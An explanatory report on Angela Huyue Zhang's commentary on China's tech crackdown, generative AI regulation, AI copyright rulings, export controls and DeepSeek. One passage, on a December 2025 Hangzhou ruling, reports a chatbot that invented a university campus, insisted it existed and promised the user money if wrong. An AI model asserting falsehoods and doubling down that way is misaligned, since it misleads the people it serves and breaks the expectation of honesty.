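# Angela Huyue Zhang's op-eds and media commentary on Chinese tech and AI

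## Who Zhang is and how she explained the 2020–2022 tech crackdown

Angela Huyue Zhang is a law professor at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how China regulates its technology companies. Since 2021 she has written regularly for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion columns to newspapers around the world. Her first columns were about the tech crackdown, Chinese agencies' campaign of antitrust, data and financial enforcement against large internet companies from late 2020 to 2022. She has since turned to artificial intelligence, the Chinese economy and American policy towards China, but her explanation of the crackdown underlies much of this later work.

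### Career and outlets

Zhang comes from Guangdong, in southern China, and was the first in her family to attend college, according to a USC profile by Hardesty (2026), *From TikTok to tech policy*. Her CV lists a law degree from Peking University and three more from the University of Chicago, where she wrote a doctoral dissertation on the economics of China's Anti-Monopoly Law under Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge. She practised bankruptcy law in New York and antitrust law in Brussels and London. She then taught at King's College London and, from 2017, at the University of Hong Kong, where she directed the centre for Chinese law. She moved to USC in 2024.

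Zhang has written two books, both for Oxford University Press. *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021) covers the bureaucratic politics behind China's competition law. *High Wire* (2024) uses the crackdown as a case study for a general model of Chinese regulation.

Her public commentary consists of signed columns, long interviews and short quotations in news reports, which her CV does not clearly separate. It says her "commentaries have appeared in" the New York Times and the Financial Times, among others, but these appear to be quotations and book coverage, not signed op-eds. The CV mentions her Project Syndicate column separately, and Hardesty describes the Financial Times as a paper that contacts her for comment. In the University of Hong Kong Faculty of Law's *In the News* (2021), a list of her media items from that winter, her own articles are in Fortune, Project Syndicate and Nikkei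 Asia, while the Financial Times items are news stories on subjects such as ByteDance's lawsuit against Tencent. The HKU Centre for Chinese Law cites a New York Times report on Alibaba's fine in its round-up of her press quotations, and ProMarket lists the New York Times among the papers that covered *High Wire*. The wording of her TIME author page dates it to 2024, which suggests she published an article there that year, but the page gives no title.

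### The crackdown and its cost

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay and a large lending business, was about to go public at a valuation of roughly $320 billion. The authorities halted the listing two days before the launch. On Christmas Eve the antitrust agency announced, in one sentence on its website, that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platform and its rivals'. Four months later it fined the company $2.8 billion. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021 against official advice, and within days it faced a cybersecurity review. By the end of the year it had announced it would leave the exchange.

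Four agencies matter to Zhang's account. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, is responsible for financial stability. The China Securities Regulatory Commission approves share listings. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces antitrust law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which took action against Didi, regulates online content, data and algorithms.

The easing began in the spring of 2022. Axios' *China's top leaders signal reprieve for tech companies* (2022) linked it to the economy, as manufacturing output had fallen sharply in April and COVID restrictions affected 373 million people. In May, Vice Premier Liu He hinted that the crackdown was ending, but investors were unconvinced, as Gordon (2022) reported in *China's economy czar hinted that Beijing's crackdown on tech stocks is coming…*.

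Estimates of the market losses differ with the date and the measure. The Los Angeles Times' *Alibaba antitrust probe causes concern on what's next for Chinese tech* (2020) reported that Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and JD.com lost nearly $200 billion in two trading sessions. In a May 2022 column that appeared in the Oman Observer as *China's golden tech grab* (2022), Zhang put the big tech firms' losses at over $1.5 trillion. Project Syndicate's interviewer gave a looser figure of more than $1 trillion in 2024. That June, in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, Zhang said that Alibaba had lost over 75% of its market value, and later that Alibaba and Tencent had lost 60 to 75%.

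Regulation does not explain all of this, since lockdowns and a weak economy also depressed prices. Still, Gordon noted that Chinese internet shares were in a bear market long before shares elsewhere fell in early 2022. The best evidence comes from single-day price moves. Zhang told Hendrix that Alibaba's shares fell more than 13% after the one-sentence announcement, a loss of over $100 billion, and rose 7% after the record fine. Investors evidently feared the open-ended investigation far more than the penalty.

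### The columns, 2021 to 2023

In her first column on the subject, *Why Is China Cracking Down on Alibaba?* (February 2021), Zhang asks why the antitrust authority took so long to act. JD.com had complained to it about Alibaba in 2015, but it acted only after Alibaba's share of Chinese online retail had fallen from above 80% in 2014 to a little over 50%. Many observers pointed to Ma's speech. Zhang accepts that the speech may have triggered the crackdown but attributes it more deeply to "regulatory inertia". In 2015 the central government had launched Internet Plus, a programme to promote digital business, and no antitrust official wanted to be seen obstructing it. The authority therefore relied on laws with small fines and on talks with the platforms before the big sales season. It also let hundreds of acquisitions by Alibaba and Tencent pass without review. When the leadership signalled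 that it wanted the firms reined in, the authority punished conduct it had long tolerated, even though the laws had not changed. Zhang warns that investors would see this as arbitrary.

In March 2021 she applied the same reasoning to Ant in a column that The ASEAN Post ran as *China's Regulatory War On Big Tech*. Scandals at two private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had persuaded Beijing to strengthen the central bank. The central bank was worried about Ant because the company lent on a vast scale without meeting banks' capital reserve rules, and because the central bank would have to rescue it if it failed. The securities regulator, by contrast, wanted large technology firms to list at home, partly to counter American threats to delist Chinese companies. It reportedly approved Ant's application in two months instead of the usual seven or more. Ma's speech gave the central bank a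 chance to act. Its newspaper published three critical commentaries, Ant's defenders in the bureaucracy fell silent, and other agencies joined in.

Zhang called the outcome "inevitable", which is too strong. One regulator had already approved the listing, and she herself described the speech as a random event. Her evidence does show that the conflict began before the speech. As she later told The Wire China, the central bank had been issuing rules for financial technology firms since 2018 and drafted stricter ones in the summer of 2020.

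In a September 2021 column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2021), Zhang doubted that the Personal Information Protection Law, China's first comprehensive privacy statute, would do much for users. The law waives consent wherever there is a "statutory basis" without specifying which statutes count, and it creates no independent data protection agency. Large companies can afford to comply, but small ones may not be able to. Zhang argued that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could never have gathered enough data to challenge the incumbents under such rules, and she concluded that the law might prove "a blessing in disguise" for the tech giants.

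Two months later, Zhang wrote about draft CAC rules that could hurt ByteDance. Her November 2021 column, which the New Zealand site interest.co.nz reprinted, explained that the privacy law let users opt out of personalised recommendations, whereas the draft would have required apps to get their explicit consent first. To show how much this matters, she noted that 25% of Apple users found and used a buried setting to refuse tracking, but 84% refused when Apple asked them directly. The business models of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao depend on personalisation. In her view, the CAC had little reason to care, because promoting business is not part of its mandate and the draft would extend its authority into areas handled by the antitrust agency. The two columns are compatible, but together they imply that the effect of regulation on incumbents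 depends on how the rules are drafted, since compliance costs can protect large platforms while an opt-in requirement can deprive them of the data they need.

By May 2022 investors hoped that "golden shares" would bring relief. These are stakes of about 1% that normally give a state investor a board seat and a veto. According to the column in the Oman Observer, such a veto might have stopped Didi's New York listing, but it would do little about pricing, working conditions or data handling, which regulators often target and boards rarely decide. A stake held by one agency also doesn't bind other agencies, or even the agency itself. A CAC-backed entity had a seat on the board of the social media company Weibo, yet the CAC fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021. But The Edge Singapore quoted Zhang that year as saying that the government's easing measures, if taken, would lift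 sentiment and valuations.

In an April 2023 column in the Taipei Times (2023), Zhang and Jin Li, a professor of management and economics at the University of Hong Kong, examined Alibaba's plan to split into six units. They saw no antitrust benefit, since Alibaba would probably keep control of the units and regulators would still treat them as one firm. They also thought the business case was weak, because independent units duplicate legal, computing and compliance work and have reason to pursue their own interests at the group's expense. They argued that a company with strong divisions under one headquarters, a structure DuPont pioneered a century ago, can give managers autonomy and take it back when conditions change. They concluded that Alibaba's share price rose because the plan, together with Ma's return to China, signalled peace with the government. A year later, Caixin Global (2024)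 described Alibaba as shrinking its scope to defend its core business, while Ma praised the new leadership's changes. This is consistent with Zhang and Li's doubts about the plan but does not test their argument about structure.

The columns share an argument that Zhang never sets out in one place. It can be put as follows:

Zhang's explanation starts from the premise that Chinese agencies answer to the leadership above them and rarely face a challenge in court, so they judge a case by how it affects their mandate, jurisdiction and standing.

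Premise 2: While the leadership favours an industry, agencies hold back, even where the law would support action.

Zhang argues that when the leadership signals a change, regulators all act at once and do too much, because each wants to show loyalty and none wants to lose jurisdiction to another.

Premise 4: Companies have little power to resist, so investors sell at any hostile signal.

Conclusion: Regulation with good reasons behind it comes late, comes all at once, and does more damage than the problem required.

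The Alibaba case supports the second premise well, and the share price after Christmas Eve supports the fourth. The third is harder to establish, because agencies competing to prove their loyalty would look much the same from outside as agencies carrying out a coordinated order. Zhang's best evidence for it is indirect. The securities regulator and the central bank plainly wanted different things from Ant, and she told S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021) that high fines raise an agency's profile and earn it "greater political merits".

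### The model in *High Wire*

Zhang first developed this into a theory in a law review article, *Agility over Stability*, and then in *High Wire*, where she calls it the "dynamic pyramid model". The pyramid has four tiers: the top leaders, the regulators, the firms, and the people and small businesses that use the platforms. Zhang describes the system as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. It is hierarchical because regulators take their cues from above. This makes regulation volatile, as agencies go through a cycle of leniency, abrupt tightening and easing. The system is fragile because centralised decisions tend to produce large errors, which the leadership corrects late.

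Information connects the three. Zhang told Hendrix that reports of a policy's side effects get lost or distorted on their way up the hierarchy. By the time leaders understand the damage, it is already severe, and the correction is equally drastic. At an October 2021 conference covered by The Edge Singapore, she said that centralisation also has an advantage, because regulators could mobilise very quickly once they recognised a problem in the technology sector.

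Each cycle also changes the next, because memories of the last crackdown make regulators cautious and investors nervous. In December 2023 the video game regulator published draft rules that it apparently considered routine, and share prices collapsed. Zhang told The Wire China that the agency had just wanted an accomplishment to report before the end of the year. The episode shows that investors were nervous, but the agency's lack of caution is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulators are cautious during the easing phase.

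Zhang applies the model widely. In *China's Tech Tightrope*, a later episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that it helps predict almost every major Chinese policy, including those on COVID-19 and the property market. In other interviews she places AI at the lenient start of a new cycle, and in January 2025 she extended the warning about fragility to American presidential power. Because the model predicts both too little regulation and too much, it can explain any outcome after the fact unless there is independent evidence of when the signal from the top changed. The crackdown offers such evidence, chiefly the halted listing in 2020 and the leadership's statements in 2022.

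In March 2024 Zhang told Project Syndicate that the crackdown had "yielded few, if any, positive outcomes", in an interview that The Strategist reprinted as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. She said that no new competitors had entered, the incumbents looked more entrenched, and capital had left consumer technology. Both this interview and her September 2021 column treat entrenchment as bad for users and small firms, even though the column spoke of a "blessing in disguise". The blessing was for incumbents, and the column presented it as a defect of the law. The column did not foresee how poorly the supposed beneficiaries would fare, since a company can keep its market position and still lose most of its value. There is also little evidence for the claim of entrenchment. Zhang told The Wire China that the competitive landscape had "hardly changed" and that Alibaba and Didi had lost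 a little market share, which is better evidence that the incumbents survived than that they grew stronger.

### Rival explanations

Xi Jinping's anger at Jack Ma would not explain why the central bank had been drafting rules for Ant's business before Ma's speech, though Zhang does not deny that the speech mattered. That anger is the familiar explanation for the crackdown in foreign news reports, and The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* calls it the "standard story".

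In *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector*, Hofman (2021), then director of the East Asian Institute in Singapore, argued that Beijing wanted capital and talent to move from shopping and delivery apps to "hard tech" such as semiconductors and new materials. He added that it risked discouraging the entrepreneurs it needed. Zhang had made much the same case nine months earlier in a Fortune op-ed, *China is leaning into antitrust regulation to stay competitive with the U.S.* (Zhang, 2021). She wrote that a larger goal of technological self-sufficiency motivated the antitrust campaign, and she cited a People's Daily editorial that scolded internet giants for selling vegetables when they should be advancing science. She also suggested that the lack of checks on antitrust officials "could actually be a strength for Beijing".

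That op-ed appeared within a week of her column on regulatory inertia, but the two give different accounts of the state. In the op-ed, it deliberately uses antitrust law as industrial policy, while in the column, its agencies react late and clumsily to signals. Both accounts could be true if the leaders had a strategy and the agencies carried it out badly, but Zhang did not say so at the time. By 2024 she was treating the shift to hard tech mainly as a consequence of the crackdown, and a disappointing one. She told Hendrix that she had been among the observers who expected the campaign to redirect investment. Instead, it had shrunk the companies best placed to compete just as the AI boom enlarged their American rivals, and had perhaps widened the gap it was meant to close.

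Others saw the crackdown as a struggle for control. Minxin Pei (2021), a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argued that the campaign was really meant to protect the Communist Party's monopoly on power. The trade analyst Daniel Ikenson, in Reason's *China's Big Tech Crackdown Shouldn't Be Cheered by Antitrust Fans in the West*, read it as a message that firms would face uncertainty until they did what Beijing wanted. Zhang told The Wire China that the idea of a deliberate assault on private business was "overly simplistic", because the government had legitimate reasons to act in every case. But a government can have a sound reason to regulate a company and also want to weaken it. The Alibaba case fits Pei's reading as well as hers, because the agency moved against familiar conduct only after a political signal. Zhang partly conceded the point to Hendrix, saying that Ant's listing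 had shown the leaders a sector that seemed "out of control" and that what followed carried "some political elements". The remaining disagreement is over what came first, and her account is stronger for Ant, where the regulatory worry is documented from 2018, than for the wider campaign.

Some commentators thought the regulators had done the sector good. The China Project's *Ant's road to redemption* defended the directives to Ant as a clear and rational remedy for predatory lending and for a business model that left others with the risk. Zhang agrees with most of this criticism of the industry but objects to how the regulators responded. "The intentions are good, but the way they go about it is problematic," she told Hendrix. She comes closest to granting that the campaign made Chinese companies more competitive when she says that harsher conditions at home gave them more reason to expand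 abroad, where firms hardened by Chinese competition, such as Temu and Shein, have done well.

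## Why she says China's AI rules help its AI companies

Zhang disagreed early with the view, common after the crackdown, that Chinese regulation mostly holds technology companies back. The first official reactions to ChatGPT seemed to confirm that view. Zhang recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law paper, that the authorities told Tencent and Ant to keep the chatbot off their platforms. In April 2023 the CAC published the world's first comprehensive draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. The next month, before the rules were final, Zhang wrote an op-ed for Nikkei Asia headlined "China Has Too Much Invested in AI to Smother Its Development". The final rules, the interim measures, took effect that August and gave her material for a fuller argument.

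### The October 2023 column

Zhang (2023), in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, starts from the changes between the draft and final rules. The draft would have made companies ensure that their training data and their models' outputs were "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer can promise. It also gave them three months to fix a model that produced prohibited content. The CAC and its partner agencies softened these duties considerably. They also limited the rules to services offered to the public and required a security assessment only for services that can influence public opinion.

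Zhang then turns to enforcement. Getting approval costs money and involves some uncertainty, but she saw no reason to think this would deter large companies with deep pockets, or that the CAC would put up needless obstacles. Two weeks after the measures took effect, the agency cleared eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, to launch chatbots. (Her paper gives the number as 11.)

Zhang argued that AI companies outside China faced greater legal risks. OpenAI faced privacy investigations in five European countries, and Italy had temporarily halted its service. The European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would require developers to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data, which could expose them to lawsuits. The United States had no comprehensive federal law, but OpenAI, Google and Meta were fighting private suits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination.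 Chinese companies could "probably expect" agencies and courts to follow Beijing's lead and treat infringements leniently, as they had in the early years of the consumer internet. She concluded that, at least in the short term, regulation would help China's AI companies more than it hindered them.

She did not recommend the approach. She warned that failing to protect citizens' legitimate interests could hurt productivity and growth in the long run, and that shielding large firms from accountability could entrench them and stifle innovation. She had made a similar complaint about how regulators treated Alibaba.

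The column's best-supported argument is its comparison of the two texts. Its point about approvals applies only to the companies best able to bear the cost. In 2021, Zhang had considered the same advantage for big firms a defect of the privacy law. The column's claim about courts was a prediction, since no Chinese court had yet ruled on a generative AI company's liability.

### Law as a signal

In the paper, Zhang uses the work of the legal scholar Richard McAdams to explain why soft rules should help an industry more than having no rules. McAdams argued that law works partly because people learn from it what others expect and can coordinate around it. Zhang thinks these "expressive" powers matter more in China than elsewhere because policy often overrides the letter of the law there, so officials and investors study legal texts for signs of what the leadership wants. Chinese agencies also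 often contradict one another, so a text signed by several agencies is more credible than a statement by one.

The CAC alone issued the April draft, but seven agencies issued the final version, including the ministries for industry and for science and the state planning commission, all of which promote AI. Where the draft demanded accuracy, the final text asks companies to take appropriate measures, a standard Zhang compares to negligence. It also drops a ban on profiling users. The draft required companies to suspend or end service to users who broke the rules, and the final text lets them issue a warning instead. Zhang infers that the officials who wanted AI to grow had prevailed over those who wanted tight control, and that investors, regulators and judges would all act accordingly.

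The measures also encourage companies, universities and public bodies to work together and share data and computing power. Zhang says this also coordinates local governments, some of which already had their own AI laws or subsidies.

She adds that the measures commit the government to little because they are interim, and that top-down coordination may not produce innovation. Outsiders cannot watch the agencies bargain, so the claim that the growth camp won is an inference from the wording of a compromise. Single-day share prices, which are good evidence for the crackdown, could also test the claim that the interim measures reassured investors.

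### Information control and its costs

Many specialists instead see the rules as a censorship tool that also burdens companies. *First Chinese Ruling on AI Model Hallucination Tort* (Tse, 2026) still described China as demanding innovation while enforcing strict content and data rules. Zhang accepts much of this, and writes in her paper that fear of losing control over public discourse has been the major driver of China's early AI regulation. But she argues that the state regulates content strictly while staying relaxed about copyright, privacy and most other harms.

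But controlling content burdens the companies that have to do it, and Zhang herself provides some of the best evidence of this. She cites lawyers who found the security assessment more demanding than earlier ones for online services. She reports that Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. She also says that licensing requirements are one reason Chinese start-ups look for customers abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules simply help the industry.

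According to figures Zhang cites from Baidu's founder, Robin Li, Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by January 2024, but only about 40 had regulatory approval. Zhang takes the gap as a sign of how much AI escapes oversight, because models for business or internal use need no licence. A critic could take it as a sign that the approval process is a bottleneck. Zhang's interviews with lawyers and legal scholars suggest that any bottleneck was easing, since from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office.

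Zhang concludes that regulators have in practice put development ahead of strict information control. The evidence better supports her more careful claim that both policies are in force at once. Information control also helped Chinese companies by keeping ChatGPT, the strongest competitor to domestic chatbots, away from Chinese users, a benefit the October column leaves out.

### Copyright in AI-generated images

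Zhang soon had a first indication of how judges would rule when the Beijing Internet Court held on 27 November 2023 that copyright could protect a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The judges reasoned that the plaintiff had shown enough originality in choosing and arranging prompts and settings, and that the program was a tool, like a camera.

Some commentators thought the copyright ruling was minor because the court ranks low in the hierarchy and Chinese judges need not follow precedent. Zhang replied, in a December 2023 column that ran in The Strategist as *China's short-sighted AI regulation*, that such decisions "both reflect and shape policy" in China. The interim measures had urged courts to be cautious and tolerant towards AI, and this court followed that guidance. Copyright gives people a reason to use AI tools and makes the output more valuable. It also removes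 a motive for artists to pass off machine-made images as their own, which matters to developers who need to know which of their training data humans produced. The US Copyright Office had taken the opposite position in three cases, including one involving a competition-winning image that an artist had tried more than 600 prompts to make.

"Short-sighted" in the headline refers to the consequences Zhang expected. Makers of similar AI images would sue one another, and the burden on the courts would make a revision of copyright law "all but inevitable". Judges would also have to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without paying. Chinese law allows free use only in narrow circumstances, but Zhang expected courts to approve more and more exceptions to help the industry. Human artists would then lose income from their old work while AI-generated content competed with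 their new work, and fewer people would create. Her paper adds that this would eventually hurt the AI companies, which already lacked good training data. She also thought mass job losses in creative industries could lead to a social crisis.

Some of this has happened. Phoebe Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases* (2026) described growing calls for clearer law, and the State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive legislation. But the surge in cases involves AI disputes in general, whereas Angela Zhang predicted disputes over similar images. The expected copyright exceptions for AI training have been slow to come. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* described the first Chinese case on the question as still pending and fair use as hard to establish under the current statute. The Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on AI disputes in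 September 2026 but left the question unsettled, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

The contrast with America has also faded. Stephens reports in *Copyright Litigation in China* that the US Copyright Office registered an AI-assisted picture in January 2025 because a human had selected and arranged its parts, and that a court in Jiangsu Province dismissed a designer's copyright claim over AI-generated images.

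### The case for common law

In February 2024, Zhang and S. Alex Yang, a professor of management science at London Business School, argued that common law, in which judges develop rules case by case, may handle generative AI better than a broad statute like the EU's (Yang and Zhang, 2024, *Common law key to regulating generative AI*).

Yang and Zhang base their argument on an economic analysis of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They found that the best rule depends on how much training data is available, how good the models already are and how fiercely the companies compete. In a new field such as generating video from text, data are plentiful. A permissive rule lets developers improve their models, and Yang and Zhang expect creators and consumers to gain as well. News is different because chatbots need a constant supply of it. If developers can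 take articles for free, publishers have less reason to produce them, and the supply of training data shrinks. Strong competition makes the shortage worse because every company wants fresh material. Better models also make it worse because writers come to rely on them and produce less original work.

If that is right, a single rule for all industries will be wrong in some of them and will go out of date as data become scarcer. Judges could rule for a video developer this year and a newspaper the next, and explain the difference by the facts of each market.

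Yang and Zhang concede that litigation is slow and expensive. A harder problem is that a judge would have to estimate how scarce data is and how strong competition is using evidence from the two parties, and an AI company can usually supply more of it than a freelance illustrator. Early precedents may also outlive the market conditions that justified them. The analysis is a good argument against a uniform rule but a weaker one against statutes in general, because legislators can write separate rules for separate industries or let a regulator adjust them.

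China has since moved some way towards deciding AI disputes case by case. In March 2026, a senior judge said that the Supreme People's Court favoured caution and would draw general rules from individual rulings, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026). This might not bring the benefits Zhang and Yang hoped for. The approach helps creators only if judges are free to rule for them, and in her December column Zhang described Chinese courts as increasingly aligning their decisions with directives from Beijing.

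### How courts have treated AI companies

The October forecast of lenient courts was first tested in a case the Guangzhou Internet Court decided on 8 February 2024. The company holding the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, had sued a website that used another firm's model to generate pictures of the character. After the suit began, the website blocked the word "Ultraman", but users could still get the pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of a character in the series. Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* explains how the court used the interim measures to decide what the website should have done. The website had given rights holders no easy way to complain, had not warned users about infringement and had not labelled its images as AI-generated, and the court held it liable.

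A version of Zhang's paper that cites events from March 2024 says that nobody had yet used China's AI laws to hold a Chinese AI firm accountable for infringement. The Guangzhou court had already done so in February.

But the penalty was close to what she had predicted. The plaintiff asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, about $1,400. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that the court also declined to order Ultraman pictures removed from the training data, because the website had not trained the model. The judges said it would be wrong to burden providers too heavily.

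Other courts have since based liability on how careful the company was. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, compare the Guangzhou ruling with two later cases, both about platforms where users could train and share small add-on models that reproduce a particular character. In September 2024 a Hangzhou court found such a platform liable for 30,000 yuan because it should have known about the Ultraman models and had not taken the necessary measures. The platform lost its appeal that December. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable for a similar model of an animated character but cleared the platform, which had taken reasonable care.

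A December 2025 ruling in Hangzhou went further in the companies' favour. A chatbot had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court held that the promise did not bind the developer. The user had to prove both fault and actual harm, and he had shown no harm. The judges added that strict liability could hinder innovation.

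National policy is similar. In March 2026, the president of the Supreme People's Court told the legislature that judges had respected the "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, 2026). Under the September guidance, a provider can be liable if someone notifies it of infringing output and it fails to act in time (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026). Users who deliberately induce a system to produce such output can also be liable.

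So Zhang was largely right if leniency means small awards and no liability without fault, but wrong if it means that AI companies can infringe without consequences. It is uncertain how much of the leniency is due to signals from Beijing. Internet law already tends to protect platforms that act promptly on complaints, and judges might have extended that principle to AI without political encouragement. Still, the judges in Guangzhou and in the chatbot case cited the needs of innovation as a reason, as one would expect from her theory.

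### The warning of a crisis

In a March 2024 interview with Project Syndicate, reprinted by The Strategist, Zhang applied the regulatory cycle to AI. She said that a lax approach "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

According to the paper, the interim measures do not cover research, internal use or services for businesses. Security assessments deal mostly with the content a model might produce, and much less with misuse or accidents. Ethics reviews depend heavily on companies and universities policing themselves, and competition makes safety a lower priority. Zhang does not think China's leaders are indifferent, and she expects them to act forcefully once a danger is plain. But the worst risks of AI are still speculative, and the reporting problems she described in *High Wire* could delay a response until the harm is irreversible. She therefore wants other countries to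 work with China on AI safety.

Chinese regulators appear to have written the rules of 2025 and 2026 without waiting for a disaster. In 2025 China issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, with supporting national standards. In 2026 it added interim measures for AI companions and other systems that imitate human conversation, which require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to give minors and the elderly extra protection. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, presents these rules as part of a steady sequence that began with recommendation algorithms, each building on the one before. She is a law professor in Beijing, and Angela Zhang's paper quotes her view that failing to develop AI is the greatest threat to China's national security. Zhang Linghan's op-ed appeared in a state newspaper and, unsurprisingly, favours the rules, but the sequence is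 real. Beijing has tightened the rules in small steps while the industry kept growing, which is not what one would expect from the regulatory cycle.

These rules mostly cover content and how chatbots deal with the public, which Angela Zhang thought the state already watched closely. They do little about AI inside factories, laboratories and companies, where she thought accidents would go unnoticed. Zhang Linghan considers it a strength that China regulates concrete, observable risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Waiting until a risk is observable may be soon enough for harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but Angela Zhang fears a harm that becomes observable only when it is already a disaster.

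## Why she thinks China could gain most from AI without the best models

American export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese AI companies, a handicap that friendly rules do not remove. Zhang began writing about this handicap in 2024. By 2026 she had come to think it might not matter most, because China could gain more from AI than the United States even if American companies kept building the best models.

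### Containment and authoritarian advantage

In May 2024 Zhang told the South China Morning Post that American attempts to contain Chinese technology could backfire. The Star ran the interview as *Beijing's intervention in Chinese markets, including tech, could strangle 'economic dynamism'*. She thought it was only "a matter of time" before China caught up in AI and semiconductors, because its government is good at mobilising resources and talent. But she was also "quite sceptical about government intervention". She expected subsidies to lead to overcapacity (more production capacity than the market can absorb at a profit), as they already had in electric vehicles and solar panels. She also expected bankruptcies at home and anti-dumping duties abroad. Less than two years later, she made overcapacity central to her case for China's strength.

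That September she went further in a column that The Strategist published as *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had released Falcon, an open-source language model that by some measures rivalled those of Meta and Alphabet. Analysts credited money, state support and cheap electricity, and Zhang added authoritarian government to the list. She argued that a state that watches its population buys a lot of facial recognition technology and gives its suppliers access to public data that Western companies would struggle to obtain legally. Such a state can also direct money through state-owned companies and sovereign wealth funds, and enforce privacy and copyright law loosely when AI development takes priority. The main difference she saw between China and the UAE was that export controls could slow China but not the UAE.

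Her best evidence is research by David Yang (not S. Alex Yang, her co-author) and colleagues, who found that Chinese AI companies that sell to the government usually innovate more and do better in the market than those that do not. This is persuasive for facial recognition, where the police are a natural customer and their video is the training data. It is much weaker evidence for language models, which learn mostly from text. Zhang concluded that a democracy could not replicate the UAE's approach, but any government with the money could adopt several of the measures she lists, such as a national strategy, public procurement and a dedicated AI university.

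### DeepSeek

American technology shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that it said could match or beat leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. In her February 2025 column, which interest.co.nz reprinted, Zhang described this as a start-up challenging an oligopoly, "a dynamic that is typically welcomed in open markets", whereas many commentators called it a new Sputnik moment.

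Zhang argued that American companies had not developed cheaper models before DeepSeek because their industry had little reason to economise. The idea was no secret, since American researchers had published methods that DeepSeek cited, and DeepSeek's own V2 model had set off a price war in China in May 2024. But Nvidia held 90% of the market for AI graphics chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. These companies also owned stakes in many of the model developers. They earned more when everyone used more computing power, so cheaper models could cut into their profits.

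This explains the incentives of Nvidia and the cloud companies better than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for computing power and would gain from needing less of it. An investor with a stake in a developer might discourage it from using less computing power, but Zhang gives no example of this.

Chinese developers, she continued, could not buy the best chips and had to be inventive, so export controls designed to cripple China's AI sector had "had the opposite effect". Later evidence partly supports this. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes continuing efficiency gains from Chinese labs. It also reports that the five largest Chinese makers of chip manufacturing equipment had recently increased their sales by 36% a year, while the Chinese sales of the five leading foreign suppliers fell by 3%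 a year. But the controls still hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States was mainly one of computing power. American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese labs have also rented computing power abroad, smuggled chips and trained on the outputs of American models, so inventiveness does not explain all of their progress.

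The claim that DeepSeek was about markets and "not great-power" competition describes the company's origins better than its later course. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous. The company began as a hedge fund's side project and at first avoided state money. By 2026, however, it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed AI fund, and it had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. The magazine attributes the shift more to a shortage of computing power than to political enthusiasm, which suggests that American export controls helped push a private company towards the Chinese state.

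### Overcapacity as an advantage

Zhang's next step was to ask whether the best models matter as much as people think. In a January 2026 column that Arab News ran as *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, she argued that AI is moving from screens into physical AI, meaning cars, drones, robots and other machines that operate in the world. Success there depends on cheap hardware in wide use, software that companies keep updating as they learn from that use, and infrastructure such as charging stations and smart roads. China's habit of building too much supplies the hardware. Her main example is the electric car, and the argument runs as follows:

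1. China has for decades rewarded local officials for meeting investment and output targets, not for earning a high return on capital.
2. Each province therefore backs its own carmakers, state banks keep lending, and the country ends up with more plants than it needs.
3. Too many carmakers compete for the same buyers, so prices fall and more people buy EVs.
4. Carmakers fit driver-assistance systems to attract customers, often at no extra charge. More than 60% of the EVs sold in China now have features that support partial automation.
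5. Every assisted mile produces data on what the sensors see, how the driver reacts and where the system may fail.
6. Carmakers use the data to improve their systems.

Zhang says overcapacity is "effectively subsidising" data collection. The state also expands data collection through a "vehicle-road-cloud" strategy, which connects cars to roadside cameras, detailed maps and traffic-management platforms, often before there is private demand.

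She sees the same pattern in drones. At least 45 localities have announced drone industrial parks and are using tax breaks and subsidies to compete for companies. DJI, which makes 70–80% of the world's civilian drones, cut prices at its Chinese online stores by more than 20%. The company says its drones spray about a third of China's farmland. The delivery platform Meituan has completed more than 600,000 orders by drone. Chinese factories install around 280,000 robots a year, roughly half the world total, and domestic manufacturers supply nearly 60% of them.

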